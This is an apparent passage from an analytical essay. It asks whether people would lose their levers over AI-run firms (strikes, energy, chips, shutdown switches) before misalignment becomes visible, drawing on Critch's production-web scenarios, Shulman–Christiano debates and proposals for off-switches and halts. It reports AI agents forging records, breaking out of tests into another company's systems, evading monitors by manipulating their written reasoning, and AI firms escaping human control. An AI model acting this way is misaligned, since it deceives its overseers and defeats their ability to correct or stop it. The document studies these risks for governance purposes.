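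| Stage | What would happen to AI production if all the people stopped working |
|---|---|
| Before adequacy | It would stop |
| Adequacy | It would fall catastrophically, but some would continue |
| Parity | It would fall, but by less than if the AI systems stopped working instead |
| Supremacy | It would increase |

AI production supremacy is the point at which people could only get in the way of AI systems in every part of making AI, from mining to power generation, as a human partner already does with a strong chess program. Cotra places this point well past bare self-sufficiency. By then, she expects that every country will depend wholly on an automated military and that AI systems could easily take over the world if they tried.

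She expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity about two years later, and supremacy within another year. The resulting systems could learn physical skills from much less data, and automating production would then mainly require introducing AI in enough places and building enough robots. Lee would presumably agree that this is the remaining work, but he expects it to take decades.

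These stages make the self-sufficiency threshold less abrupt than Cotra's earlier definition suggests. A walkout just after adequacy could no longer stop AI production completely but would still cripple it, which might slow the firms enough for officials to use another lever. At parity, a walkout would do less damage, and at supremacy it would help the firms.

Adequacy would also be hard to notice. Cotra points out that no company would hand its research over to AI systems that could barely manage it, so nobody would see them working alone. The same is probably true of power stations and chip factories, where people could go on working for years without knowing that the sites could run without them.

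### When governments stop needing their citizens

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues explain how people might come to depend on automated firms while losing influence over them. People influence companies and governments openly by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also have influence simply because companies and governments need their work. In the United States, consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, and workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century.

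If AI systems do most of the work, wages shrink, and so does the tax governments collect from workers. Governments then depend mainly on taxes from automated companies. A government that no longer needs skilled, healthy workers to fund its budget has less reason to educate them, keep them healthy or give them a say. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which depend on income such as oil revenue. Rulers there can use the money to keep the army and other powerful groups loyal, and citizens who pay little tax tend to participate less in politics.

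Soldiers and police also check a government's power, because even a dictator needs people to carry out orders, and those people can refuse. A government with automated security forces would not need their cooperation.

Taxing the firms and sharing the money would keep people fed, but it would make them depend on the government for their income while the government depended on the firms for its revenue. Suppose, hypothetically, that a government gets 70 per cent of its revenue from automated firms and uses it to pay most people's living costs. If it shut the firms down, it would lose that revenue just as people needed more help. People could therefore cross the reliance threshold through the government's budget, even if the firms made nothing essential.

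People may also lose their alternatives to automation before it arrives. *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that companies and workers will stop investing in skills that they expect machines to replace. A water company that expected to automate its pumps might stop training operators. By the time officials wanted to disconnect the software, the last people who could run the pumps by hand might have retired.

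Kulveit and colleagues describe a stage of "relative disempowerment" in which people grow richer while their share of the economy and its decisions shrinks. In the later stage of "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to afford land, energy and food because AI systems outbid them. The reliance threshold could easily fall in the earlier stage, while people are still growing richer and few voters would see a reason to build alternatives.

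The comparison with oil states has limits. Norway earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, but it had strong institutions before it found oil, and it still taxes its citizens heavily. This suggests that a government can remain accountable to its people after it gains another source of income, at least if it was accountable before. Every government so far has also still needed some human workers.

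### What ten hours without power cost Spain

The power cut across mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 gives some idea of the harm a shutdown can do. It lasted about ten hours, and officials confirmed seven deaths in Spain and one in Portugal.

*Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) used death records from 2010 to 2024 to estimate how many people would have died without the blackout. In Spain, about 167 more people than expected died on the day of the blackout and the two days after it, an increase of 2.4 per cent. The plausible range was 28 to 300, and women aged 85 or over accounted for more than half of the increase. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) had earlier estimated a similar figure of 147, but its range included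 zero.

Konstantinoudis and Riou found no clear increase in Portugal, or in Spain over the whole week. One explanation is that some very frail people died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have.

The economic cost was small. CaixaBank Research's *The economic impact of the blackout in detail* estimates from card payments and cash withdrawals that household spending in Spain fell by 34 per cent that day. More than half of the lost spending returned within two days, and the blackout reduced the quarter's GDP by less than 0.1 per cent.

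A permanent shutdown would have no such rebound. If spending had stayed 34 per cent lower for a month, CaixaBank's method would give a loss of about 6 per cent of the quarter's GDP, more than 60 times its estimate for the blackout. That is probably too low for a month without electricity, because the 34 per cent fall was on a day when shops traded normally until 12:33, and stocks of food, fuel and medicine would have run down as the month went on.

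Shutting down AI-run firms could do less harm per day than a blackout, because people would still have light, refrigeration and telephones. But during Spain's blackout, shopkeepers and nurses were still there and knew how to do their jobs. *How do we pay when the power goes out?* (González Constán, 2026) describes how cash let people keep buying things when electronic payments failed. An automated economy might have no cash, no shopkeepers and nobody who remembered how shops got their stock.

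Cloud failures are a closer comparison in one respect, because they stop software but leave the power on elsewhere. In October 2026, a faulty underground cable cut the main power supply to one of Google's London data centres, which had the same effect as using the energy lever on that site. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Google's services had problems for about six hours and that the failure affected banks, courts and hospitals.

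In November, a failure at Microsoft disrupted email and office software for about 38 hours, severely for 18 of them. Howard (2026), in *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M*, explains that losses were limited partly because people could easily work in other ways. Insured losses leave out much of the damage, since many policies pay only after the first eight to 12 hours. CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026) reports an estimated cost to the United States of more than $6 billion from this and other recent technology failures, roughly 0.2 per cent of the country's monthly output.

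For now, then, people can get through a day or two without even very widely used software. *Beyond Code* (2025) cites an earlier study of Italian software developers who lost access to ChatGPT. Their overall output didn't change significantly over a short period, and less experienced developers did better without it. Developers who lost their AI tools today might cope much less well. If each interruption of the same length did more harm than the last, officials would know that the reliance threshold was getting closer.

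### A city's food supplier and a factory in the desert

Because the thresholds are separate, there are four possible situations.

| | People can do without the firms | People can't do without the firms |
|---|---|---|
| **Firms need people** | Withholding labour or supplies works at a tolerable cost | Withholding works but does too much harm |
| **Firms don't need people** | Withholding fails, but force may be cheap | Withholding fails, and force does too much harm |

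By the end of Critch's story, the production web is in the bottom-right corner because it supplies itself and controls the supply of people's basic needs. The other two difficult cases leave people with more choices.

Suppose an AI-run firm grows, stores and delivers most of the food for a city of a million people, and needs 2,000 technicians to keep its machines running. If they all walked out, the firm would stop within a week. The city has five days of food in reserve, and other suppliers need six weeks to take over, so residents would go without enough food for about a month. The technicians live in the city too, so they would probably not walk out.

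The technicians could still refuse to install new machines while maintaining the old ones. The city would still have food, but the firm would stop growing. Officials could also ask other suppliers to start preparing a month before the walkout, which would prevent most of the shortage. While the firm still needs people, they have time to become less dependent on it, provided they start before it replaces the technicians with robots.

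Suppose that a group of automated mines, chip factories and solar farms in a desert needs nothing from people and sells nothing to them. A strike, a fuel embargo or a fine would have no effect. Officials would have to send people to disable the machines, or destroy them from the air, but nobody would go hungry as a result.

That low cost allows officials to act on much weaker evidence. By the earlier rule for false alarms, if disabling the desert site cost £20 million and would prevent £200 billion of harm, a 0.01 per cent chance that the alarm was real would be enough. But officials would have to act before the site could defend itself or spread elsewhere, and they might be slow to learn that anything was wrong. They would have to notice the site from outside, because it would have no employees to report what they saw and no customers to complain.

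## Whether the levers are lost before the danger is seen

Critch's stories assume that people lose the levers before they agree to use them. One can also argue for this order of events directly:

1. The levers weaken as automation spreads.
2. Prosperity hides misalignment until late.
3. A country that stops alone falls behind its rivals, so governments leave working levers unused.
4. Therefore, people lose the levers before they pull them.

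The conclusion depends on premise 1. If the levers never stopped working, many people might die because of a late warning or a long political quarrel, but people could still stop the firms. Premise 1 also needs only one of premises 2 and 3 to support the conclusion. If nobody sees the danger in time, it makes no difference whether rivals could have agreed to act. If no government dares to stop alone, an early warning doesn't help, as in version 1c of the production web, where people ask their governments for a shutdown and don't get one. The narrower claim that people lose the levers before they *see* the danger depends on premise 2 but not on premise 3.

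The premises also have to be true in a strong form. A weakened lever may still work, so premise 1 has to mean that the lever stops working before officials can notice, decide and act. The list of premises doesn't mention speed, which decided the outcome in the earlier invented example. It also omits the assumption that the firms are misaligned, which matters because people might never need the levers if the firms served them well.

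Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is an 80 per cent chance that the levers expire, a 50 per cent chance that the warning comes too late, and a 50 per cent chance that governments fail to act on a warning that comes in time. Then:

chance of losing the levers unused = 0.8 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) = 60 per cent

Better monitoring that cut the chance of a late warning to 10 per cent would lower the result only to 44 per cent. If the chance that governments ignore a timely warning also fell to 10 per cent, the result would be 15 per cent.

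Critics therefore have to refute premise 1 or weaken both of the others. In the discussion under *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Carl Shulman, who researches the risks of advanced AI, argued against premises 2 and 3. Paul Christiano's arguments mainly concern premise 1. Their dispute with Critch depends on whether people can trust AI advisers, whether rivals can agree, and how fast the economy grows.

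### Whether AI advisers would warn governments

Shulman pointed out in 2021 that a few governments hold most of the power to stop such firms. He put the combined economies of the United States, its NATO allies and Japan at more than $40 trillion and China's at more than $14 trillion, in a world economy of more than $130 trillion. That is about 42 per cent of the total, but his world figure appears to be adjusted for differences in local prices while the others aren't. On a consistent measure, the share was closer to two thirds. He added that these countries dominate AI and computing even more.

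Governments regulate companies, and have invaded small countries, for reasons much less serious than human extinction. Shulman argued that they would also act against the production web if someone told them where it was heading, and that their own AI systems would tell them. Those systems would only have to be honest enough not to lie about a coming catastrophe. They could warn leaders that unregulated competition would kill them along with everyone else, and help them catch a company that was trying to overthrow the government. The people who hold the levers might then see the danger even if prosperity hid it from the public.

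Christiano and the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected that the firms in the stories seem to fail their own owners. Christiano asked how a company whose software wanted to benefit its shareholders could end up producing only for production's sake, and why an automated chief executive wouldn't just explain the problem to the board. Critch replied that the board would already have told the software to stop checking in, because check-ins slowed the company down and its competitors had given them up. The software might warn that its decisions would match the board's wishes less closely, and the board would tell it to go ahead anyway. Christiano considered software that keeps its owners content from day to day while drifting away from what they want a central example of misalignment.

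Critch and Shulman were partly arguing about what "alignment" means. Critch treated it as a matter of degree and worried about small errors accumulating, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. Shulman meant something more modest, a system that tries to help its user and doesn't lie, and he thought this would remove most of the risk. His standard seems more relevant to the people who hold a lever, because they need one believable warning in time rather than a million perfect decisions.

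But the adviser also has to see the danger, and leaders have to ask and listen. Another commenter imagined leaders who hand military decisions to AI systems that mean well but bargain badly. The systems sincerely recommend automatic threats, which set off a war that moves too fast for anyone to stop. Shulman doubted that leaders would irreversibly hand over such decisions to systems that forecast the risk so badly. The commenter was less sure, since leaders might see a system do well at many tasks and wrongly assume it was good at this one.

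The events of 2026 are mixed evidence on whether AI systems can be trusted. OpenAI's agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but some of them forged parts of their records. They were working on a task, not answering a minister's question, so it would take a separate test to find out whether an AI system would be willing to warn a government about an economy that is making the country rich.

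*The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (2026; ASI means artificial superintelligence) questions whether leaders would act on such a warning. It argues that most takeover stories are about whether a brilliant AI could defeat a fairly competent civilisation, and neglect the possibility that a mediocre AI could defeat an incompetent one. As evidence, it lists real blunders. At OpenAI, a bug reversed the sign of a training reward, so a model learned to produce the most sexually explicit text it could. The team was asleep and noticed only after the training had finished. The director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs had to run to her computer to stop an AI agent from deleting her email.

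The essay then describes a scenario in which companies reject a safety method because it adds 2 per cent to their costs, a minister orders a developer to drop safety tests that are delaying a product, and officials play down early warnings, even deaths. All of this could happen without prosperity hiding the danger, so the essay challenges Shulman even if every adviser is honest. However, the past blunders it lists were small, and people who make careless mistakes with an email program may take more care with a threat to their lives. One reader also replied that less capable AI would be less likely to kill everyone, and that a large disaster might wreck the chip factories and laboratories needed for further AI development, which would give survivors another chance to act.

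### Competition as a reason not to act

Premise 3 implies that leaders may do nothing even if the warning arrives and they believe it. In version 1c, being stricter than other countries would put any country at too great a disadvantage, and the British government reasoned similarly when it rejected the kill switch.

Shulman thought the great powers could escape this trap because they are few enough to bargain and far enough ahead of everyone else to give up a lot for safety and still lead. He expected leaders to treat the danger like nuclear war, which would kill them personally, rather than like climate change, where the benefits of acting go largely to other people and later generations. He thought it possible but unlikely that the United States and China, even with aligned advisers, would wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks.

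The problem leaders face depends on how dangerous they believe the race to be. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country gains 10 if it carries on while its rival stops, loses 10 if it stops while its rival carries on, and loses 1,000 in a catastrophe. Suppose also that a second country in the race adds only a tenth to the risk.

| | Leaders think one country carrying on creates a 0.5 per cent risk | Leaders think it creates a 5 per cent risk |
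|---|---|---|
| If the rival stops | Carrying on gains 10 and costs 5 in expected harm, so carry on | Carrying on gains 10 and costs 50, so stop |
| If the rival carries on | Stopping costs 10 and avoids 0.5, so carry on | Stopping costs 10 and avoids 5, so carry on |

When leaders think the risk is small, each country does better by carrying on, whether or not its rival stops, and both would be tempted to cheat on an agreement. When they think the risk is large, neither wants to carry on if it is sure the other has stopped, but neither will stop alone. An agreement that lets each government check on the other could then be enough for both to stop. Better evidence of danger makes a joint stop much easier to maintain, though it doesn't make stopping alone sensible, at least with these numbers.

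Critch makes a similar point with his example of friends on their way to a restaurant, where it can be easier to persuade the whole group not to go than to persuade one person to leave the group. Premise 3 is not a general law of competition. Research that Critch cites found that competition has sometimes pushed safety standards up, or towards the middle, and that the effect probably differs between industries.

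Two proposals from 2025 and 2026 would have the United States and China slow AI development together. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts terms for a coalition led by the two countries. Its members would restrict large-scale AI training and dangerous research but keep today's safe applications, so they would give up less by stopping. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) describes a future in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026), a post from Cotra's newsletter, calls this plan an arms control deal under which neither country would have to worry that the other was cutting corners.

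Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) how the agreement comes about. By the late 2020s, several alarming episodes have convinced the US government that events are out of control, but its analysts still insist that China will carry on if the United States slows down alone. This case matches the right-hand column of the table. The danger is visible and premise 2 has failed, but premise 3 alone keeps the government from acting until it reaches a deal with China.

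These proposals show that a joint stop is conceivable, not that governments will choose one. The AI Futures Project presents its scenario as a recommendation that is plausible enough to aim for, not as a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers think people can slow the arrival of superintelligence but can't prevent it. Semafor reports criticism from people who want faster AI development and dismiss the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. If leaders agree with those critics, the left-hand column applies, and even a well-designed agreement would be fragile.

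Shulman said his argument could fail if AI let tiny companies or countries match the great powers in AI, or in weapons of mass destruction, before the great powers could block them. An agreement between two governments would then leave out many of the people who could cause a catastrophe. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that the spread of AI systems skilled at hacking and virology will make catastrophic attacks easier for rogue groups. Cheaper training would also help small groups catch up, so the great powers have a reason to agree while they are still ahead.

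Critch asked Shulman how confident he was that American and Chinese institutions would avoid a race to the bottom. Critch himself saw at least a 10 per cent chance that, this century, two or more cultures would gradually give up control over their technology until humanity died out against its will. He put the chance of a takeover by a single AI system or group at no more than about 3 per cent. Both estimates had fallen over the previous three years because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss such outcomes and governments were pressing to regulate technology companies.

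By October 2024, he had become much more pessimistic about the risk of losing control of a single AI system. *My Theory of Change for Working in AI Healthtech* gives a 35 per cent chance that people fatally lose control of one of the first AI systems with general human-level abilities, on top of the 50 per cent for gradual loss. He had also come to stress that obedient AI wouldn't prevent the gradual loss, because some people would willingly use it to build an economy without humans. A commenter replied that people who strongly oppose human extinction hold most of the world's economic and political power. The commenter thought they mainly lack agreement about where events are heading and which policies would help, and that AI could help them agree sooner. This reply depends on whether they could trust the AI.

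### How quickly ruthless firms gain ground

Christiano doubted that firms with no interest in people would outgrow the rest quickly enough to matter. He imagined an economy in which the average saving rate is 99 per cent. A ruthless firm reinvests nearly everything, while somebody who also cares about human welfare saves 95 per cent and spends the rest. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, he said, the more generous saver's share would have fallen by about half.

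If growth is proportional to saving, the share falls less than that. The saver's wealth grows 10,000^(95/99)-fold, or about 6,900-fold, so:

share left = 10,000^(95/99) ÷ 10,000 ≈ 0.69

The saver keeps about 69 per cent of the original share and is thousands of times richer. On the same assumption, the result changes quickly as the gap in saving widens.

| Saving rate, against an average of 99 per cent | Share left after 10,000-fold growth | Growth in the saver's own wealth |
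|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent | 69 per cent | 6,900-fold |
| 90 per cent | 43 per cent | 4,300-fold |
| 80 per cent | 17 per cent | 1,700-fold |
| 50 per cent | 1 per cent | 100-fold |

Nobody on an ordinary income can save 95 per cent of it, so Christiano's example describes people who are already rich. But suppose a group starts by spending three quarters of its income, earns the same return as everyone else, and never increases its spending. As the group grows richer, it saves a larger part of its income, and its share of the economy stops falling at about 27 per cent of the original level. Meeting human needs takes up most of the group's income at the start and very little later, which supports Christiano's view that keeping people safe and comfortable costs little in the long run. People who own nothing and lose their wages to automation would have no savings to grow.

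Christiano also noted that taxes usually move far more money from high savers to low savers than this gap would. Low-tax countries might attract the ruthless firms, but he expected that to happen even more slowly. He thought countries lose far more when others seize their wealth in war.

The number of years matters too, because officials' delays don't get shorter as the economy speeds up. At 3 per cent a year, 10,000-fold growth takes about 312 years. Kokotajlo argues in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) that GDP could double every year even if governments slowed AI down. At that pace, the same growth would take just over 13 years, less than a third of the time between Doll's result on asbestos and the EU's ban. The saver in Christiano's example keeps 69 per cent in both cases, but people have far less time to notice and correct a mistake in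 the faster one.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) rejects forecasts of a sudden take-off. It argues that if AI resembles earlier technologies, drastic measures to control a superintelligence will do more harm than good. On that view, premise 1 might still be true, but the levers would weaken slowly enough for ordinary politics to respond. People who expect the economy to double every year and people who expect normal growth can therefore disagree about whether action is urgent, even when they have the same facts about power plants.

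Even a correct savings calculation would only partly answer premise 1, because a firm's share of the economy doesn't determine whether officials can stop it. A ruthless firm with 1 per cent of the market and its own solar farms could be harder to stop than one with 30 per cent that depends on the grid. Christiano also accepted that well-meaning firms would automate fully, which would weaken physical levers over them. The protection in his argument is instead that owners who care about human welfare can pay for defences against the rest if they keep most of the world's wealth.

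Critch agreed that supporting humans would cost little in the long run but thought ruthlessness would bring a larger advantage early on. He imagined two cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. A group that cares more about efficient business emerges within A, changing things too gradually for the leaders of A and B to call a meeting about it. The group makes A more productive, and A begins to threaten B. By then A's leaders are too weak to suppress the group, so B lets a similar one grow. Each step is too small to alarm a regulator, but together the steps determine who controls both economies.

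Christiano asked why the ruthless group would grow faster, since people who care about human welfare can also invest and use the same efficient software. Critch answered that the easiest way to gain influence may be to copy or invest in ruthless firms, and that these firms would cooperate well with one another because they all share the same simple goal. Christiano replied that an American widget maker that gave its methods to Chinese competitors would lose money and shrink, so competition should discourage that kind of cooperation. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained, but human-run firms can make such deals too. He gave no example that would distinguish the ruthless firms, which is the weakest part of his reply.

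His case is stronger if caring about people is a continuing disadvantage. In a later online debate about *Gradual Disempowerment*, one participant considered two AI companies in a winner-takes-all race. The careful company's lead is equally likely to be anything from three months behind to three months ahead, and it spends one month on extra safety work that has an even chance of success. It then has a one in six chance of winning with safe AI, compared with an even chance of winning if it had skipped the work. That is a severe setback, but it happens only once. If the company had to slow down every month to check each new system, the disadvantage would accumulate as it does for the low savers in the table. The participants disagreed about whether safety work would slow a company once or repeatedly.

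### Slow firms and constant vigilance

In a review reprinted in *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase* (2023), Adam Shimi rated Critch's post among the most important writing on AI timelines and catastrophe, although some of its assumptions didn't convince him. In a comment under the post, he explained that he mainly doubted the assumption of efficiency. In nearly every version of Critch's scenario, a large part of the economy always finds and adopts the most efficient arrangement, but real companies can stay inefficient for a long time if they are big enough, and customers may object to automation. Shimi thought Critch could deal with most of these problems by working out the scenarios in more detail.

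Inefficiency would delay the loss of the levers. A hospital chain that keeps its human managers out of habit also keeps people who could run it without the software. But if power companies and chipmakers automate quickly while shops and hospitals lag, people could lose the energy and compute levers in an economy that still looks mostly human.

Another commenter asked whether people could live safely alongside imperfect AI by staying permanently vigilant. The AI systems would honestly pursue profit or approval instead of what people really want. Regulators would control them through monitoring and strong institutions, and would limit the competition that pushes firms to escape control. The commenter saw Christiano's own failure story as a possible counterexample, because its inspections work for a while and then collapse. Christiano would rather fix the misalignment itself, whereas Critch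 thinks better institutions are sometimes the more realistic remedy.

It is much easier to stay vigilant for a limited time than forever. If people had a 2 per cent chance each year of a lapse serious enough to lose the levers, they would have about a 77 per cent chance of keeping them for 13 years and a 36 per cent chance of keeping them for 50. The yearly risk would probably be higher in an economy that doubled every year, because regulators would have twice as much to inspect each year and little more time to do it.

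## Ways to keep a halt possible

An off-ramp is an arrangement that people make in advance so that they can still halt or reverse automation later. American officials could order data centres onto backup power at short notice because they had already settled who gives the order and how to carry it out. Nobody has made a comparable arrangement for a misaligned economy, but companies and researchers have built or proposed parts of one. Four tests show how much each part is worth:

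- **Who can trigger it?** If only the firms can, it fails as soon as they have a reason not to.
- **How fast does it take effect?**
- **Does it work without the firms' cooperation?**
- **Can people reverse it?** Ministers will act on weaker evidence if they can undo a mistake within days.

An off-ramp helps either by shortening a lag or by making a lever last longer, and one alone may not be enough. In the faster case of the earlier invented example, the energy lever expires in month 18, but decision-makers need 18 months to believe the evidence and nine more to decide. Even a switch that worked instantly would be used nine months too late. If governments agreed beforehand what evidence would trigger it, and so decided in one month, they would still be one month late. To act in time, they would also have to postpone the lever's expiry, for instance by limiting how fast the firms could build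 their own power plants.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's staff let a test continue after a monitoring tool had flagged it, and two weeks later agents from the company's tests broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out a new procedure. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each word or part of a word, and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough AI investigators. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a detection. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

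The procedure shortens all three delays inside the company, and a pause should follow within about an hour of the first finding. When staff are unsure, the test now stops, whereas in June it carried on. The monitoring takes a lot of computing power, about 20 per cent as much as the activity it covers.

OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers the page, and on tools that would stop every test of a given type at once. Axios reports that its goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". That would remove the human delay, but a shutdown would then depend entirely on the monitor raising an alarm. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), warns in *An Alien Mind* that the company can rely less and less on reading its models' written reasoning, because the models are getting better at manipulating that reasoning and can do more without writing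 it down.

OpenAI has also lifted a halt in stages. After the break-in, it stopped some of its training for two weeks. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes this as the company's first pause in development over safety concerns. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, smaller-scale work then continued under stricter controls, while the company held back some larger training runs for longer.

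None of this would stop an automated economy. The procedure covers OpenAI's own training and tests, but an AI-run firm could use another developer's model or a copy it had downloaded. The monitors look for break-ins, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards, so they would not flag a factory that legally sold all its output to other factories. Pausing the software that manages a city's food deliveries could also empty the shops, whereas pausing a test inconveniences only researchers.

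One developer's pause also doesn't bind the others. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic saw no need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own report. Anthony Aguirre, head of the campaign group Future of Life Institute, told Axios that keeping humans in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause" (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). Pachocki largely agrees. He writes that OpenAI will hold back alone where necessary, but he wants governments to make international coordination a top priority.

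### Building a switch and using it

The governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has worked out the most detailed plans for stopping AI development worldwide. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) distinguishes an "off switch" from a "halt". The off switch is the equipment, law and institutions that would let humanity stop dangerous AI development and deployment on demand. The halt is a worldwide moratorium that governments could impose once they had the switch. It would last until researchers had good reason to think that development could resume without a risk of catastrophe, which might take decades.

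Barnett and Scher want both a halt and the switch, but they argue that even people who see no need for a halt should want the switch, because it ought to be uncontroversial that humanity can stop a technology if it decides to. The switch would also help governments that worry more about terrorism or war than about misalignment.

Building the ability to halt AI is hard to separate in practice from deciding to use it. Governments would have to register chips, inspect data centres and negotiate with rivals, so some of the cost and intrusion would begin long before anyone decided on a halt. Companies that feared a halt would also have good reason to oppose these preparations.

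MIRI's April 2026 *Summary* describes how governments might come to use the infrastructure for a halt. A disaster that the United States or the wider world recognised as a warning could lead to a short national or international pause. Governments would use the pause to arrange a longer moratorium, under which narrow AI for purposes such as medical research could continue. They might also act before a disaster, because the first one could be too large to recover from. MIRI expects the infrastructure to take years to build, and to become harder to build if more companies and countries learn to make advanced chips.

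A finished switch would cut the time needed to carry out a halt from years to perhaps days. It would also shorten the time needed to decide on one, because diplomats and lawyers would already have settled the terms. Chip records and inspections might reveal a secret training project, but they would not show that a legal, profitable company had stopped serving people.

The off switch also still needs much research. Barnett and Scher list about 400 open questions, including which chips governments would need to monitor after a halt and how to respond in an emergency. They rate the risk of war, misuse and loss of control as low if an off switch is built and a halt follows, and the risk of misuse and loss of control as high under today's light regulation. These ratings are their own judgements, and their institute, MIRI, has long favoured a halt. They acknowledge that the plan is difficult to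 carry out, would delay AI's benefits and is not a complete strategy.

### What has to exist years ahead

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) list 35 measures that could form part of a switch and grade how ready the technology is. They find no technical obstacle to 15 of them. Another 12 need significant work, and eight have no working prototype. The table gives a selection, and its last two columns are inferences from how each measure works.

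| Measure | Readiness in 2025 | Effect on timing | When governments have to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments | High | Shortens execution, because officials know where to go | Before the chips leave the factory |
| Inspecting data centres | High | Shortens detection and execution | Months ahead |
| Chips that report their location or enforce limits | Low | Shortens execution | Years ahead |
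| Controlling chipmaking machines and materials | Medium | Postpones expiry of the compute lever | Before a rival can make its own |
| Closing chip factories in a way rivals can check | High | Postpones expiry | Weeks ahead, once governments agree |
| Protecting models from theft | Medium | Postpones expiry | Before training a dangerous model |
| Limiting the open release of models | High | Postpones expiry | Before the release |
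| Banning research on more efficient training | Medium | Postpones expiry | Before the discovery |

A measure's technical readiness is a poor guide to how soon governments need to start on it. Tracking shipments needs no new technology, but a government that starts in 2030 will have to search for every chip that changed hands before then. Barnett and colleagues therefore want international tracking to begin soon. Chips with built-in controls, such as the licensed chips described earlier, need the longest lead time. The low grade for location tracking is probably out of date, since developers now have working prototypes. Governments get only one chance to prevent a theft, an open release or a research discovery.

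Chip factories are large, expensive and easily damaged, and rivals can check whether one has closed from satellite images and its electricity use. Barnett and colleagues therefore propose a worldwide moratorium on making advanced AI chips. They think one country could impose it alone as a last resort, and that it might delay dangerous AI by decades even if governments did not restrict existing chips or research.

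That seems optimistic, because a moratorium, like the supply ban discussed earlier, acts slowly, and developers keep learning to use fewer chips. The moratorium depends less on cooperation than the ban does, since chip buyers have no say in whether the factories run. But if computing capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, a moratorium that starts two years late will leave about 11 times as much computing power in use.

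Barnett and colleagues have separate suggestions for emergencies. Investigators could trace a rogue AI to particular machines through its internet address. Cloud companies, financial services and online job platforms could check that their customers are real people, which would make it harder for the AI to rent computers, move money or hire help. They also recommend circuit breakers for markets, power grids and supply chains, to stop one failure from setting off others.

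Stock exchanges already have such breakers, which suspend trading automatically when prices fall too far. They pass all four tests because nobody has to make a decision, they act within seconds, traders can't refuse, and trading resumes after a set time. A similar breaker could suspend automated firms' orders for, say, grain or gas if their purchases jumped suddenly. But circuit breakers respond to sudden shocks, and most of the damage in Critch's production web comes from steady growth.

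### The proposed agreement with China

Scher and colleagues have drafted an agreement that shows what a halt might involve. The United States and China would be the first members of its executive council, and other countries would join later. The agreement would mainly limit the number of calculations a developer can use to train a model.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
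| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Free |
| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together | Only in a monitored facility |
| Research towards superintelligence, or that would make cheating easier | Banned |
| Using existing models, and building narrow AI such as self-driving cars | Allowed |

The upper limit of 10²⁴ training operations is strict. Two openly available models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took about four and five times that many. The limit of 16 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, is meant to keep unmonitored groups far below the training limit. If each H100 performs 500 trillion useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about four years to reach it.

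Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research, which they admit is normally a bad idea. They cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. To keep the same margin of safety, governments would have to lower the limit from 16 chips to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three, at which point they would have to monitor ordinary computers. A research ban would slow this decline. They think it is enforceable because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research.

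Neither leading country would trust the other, so each would use its own intelligence services to look for hidden chips. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to monitored chips. A country that broke the rules would face diplomatic pressure, then sanctions, and eventually other action to disrupt its project. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries stopped but did not make others comply, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

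Governments could lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a record of success over several years and broadly agreed that their methods would work on a superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to continue development. These conditions are demanding enough that the agreement could last for decades.

An AI-run economy could still develop under this agreement, because companies could keep using existing models, which might already be good enough to run many businesses. Scher and colleagues accept that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its everyday use as well as new training, and that this would be more intrusive. The agreement would still slow the arrival of AI that can replace people throughout industry, so several levers would keep working for longer. It would also put inspectors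 in every large data centre, so officials who wanted to shut down a firm's software would know where to find it.

### Carlsmith's case for brakes

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, supports "building the brakes", though he is unsure how often people should use them. At some stage, alignment research may need more time than a race between developers allows. He thinks that anyone who accepts this could happen but rejects any restraint is planning for humanity to die if it does.

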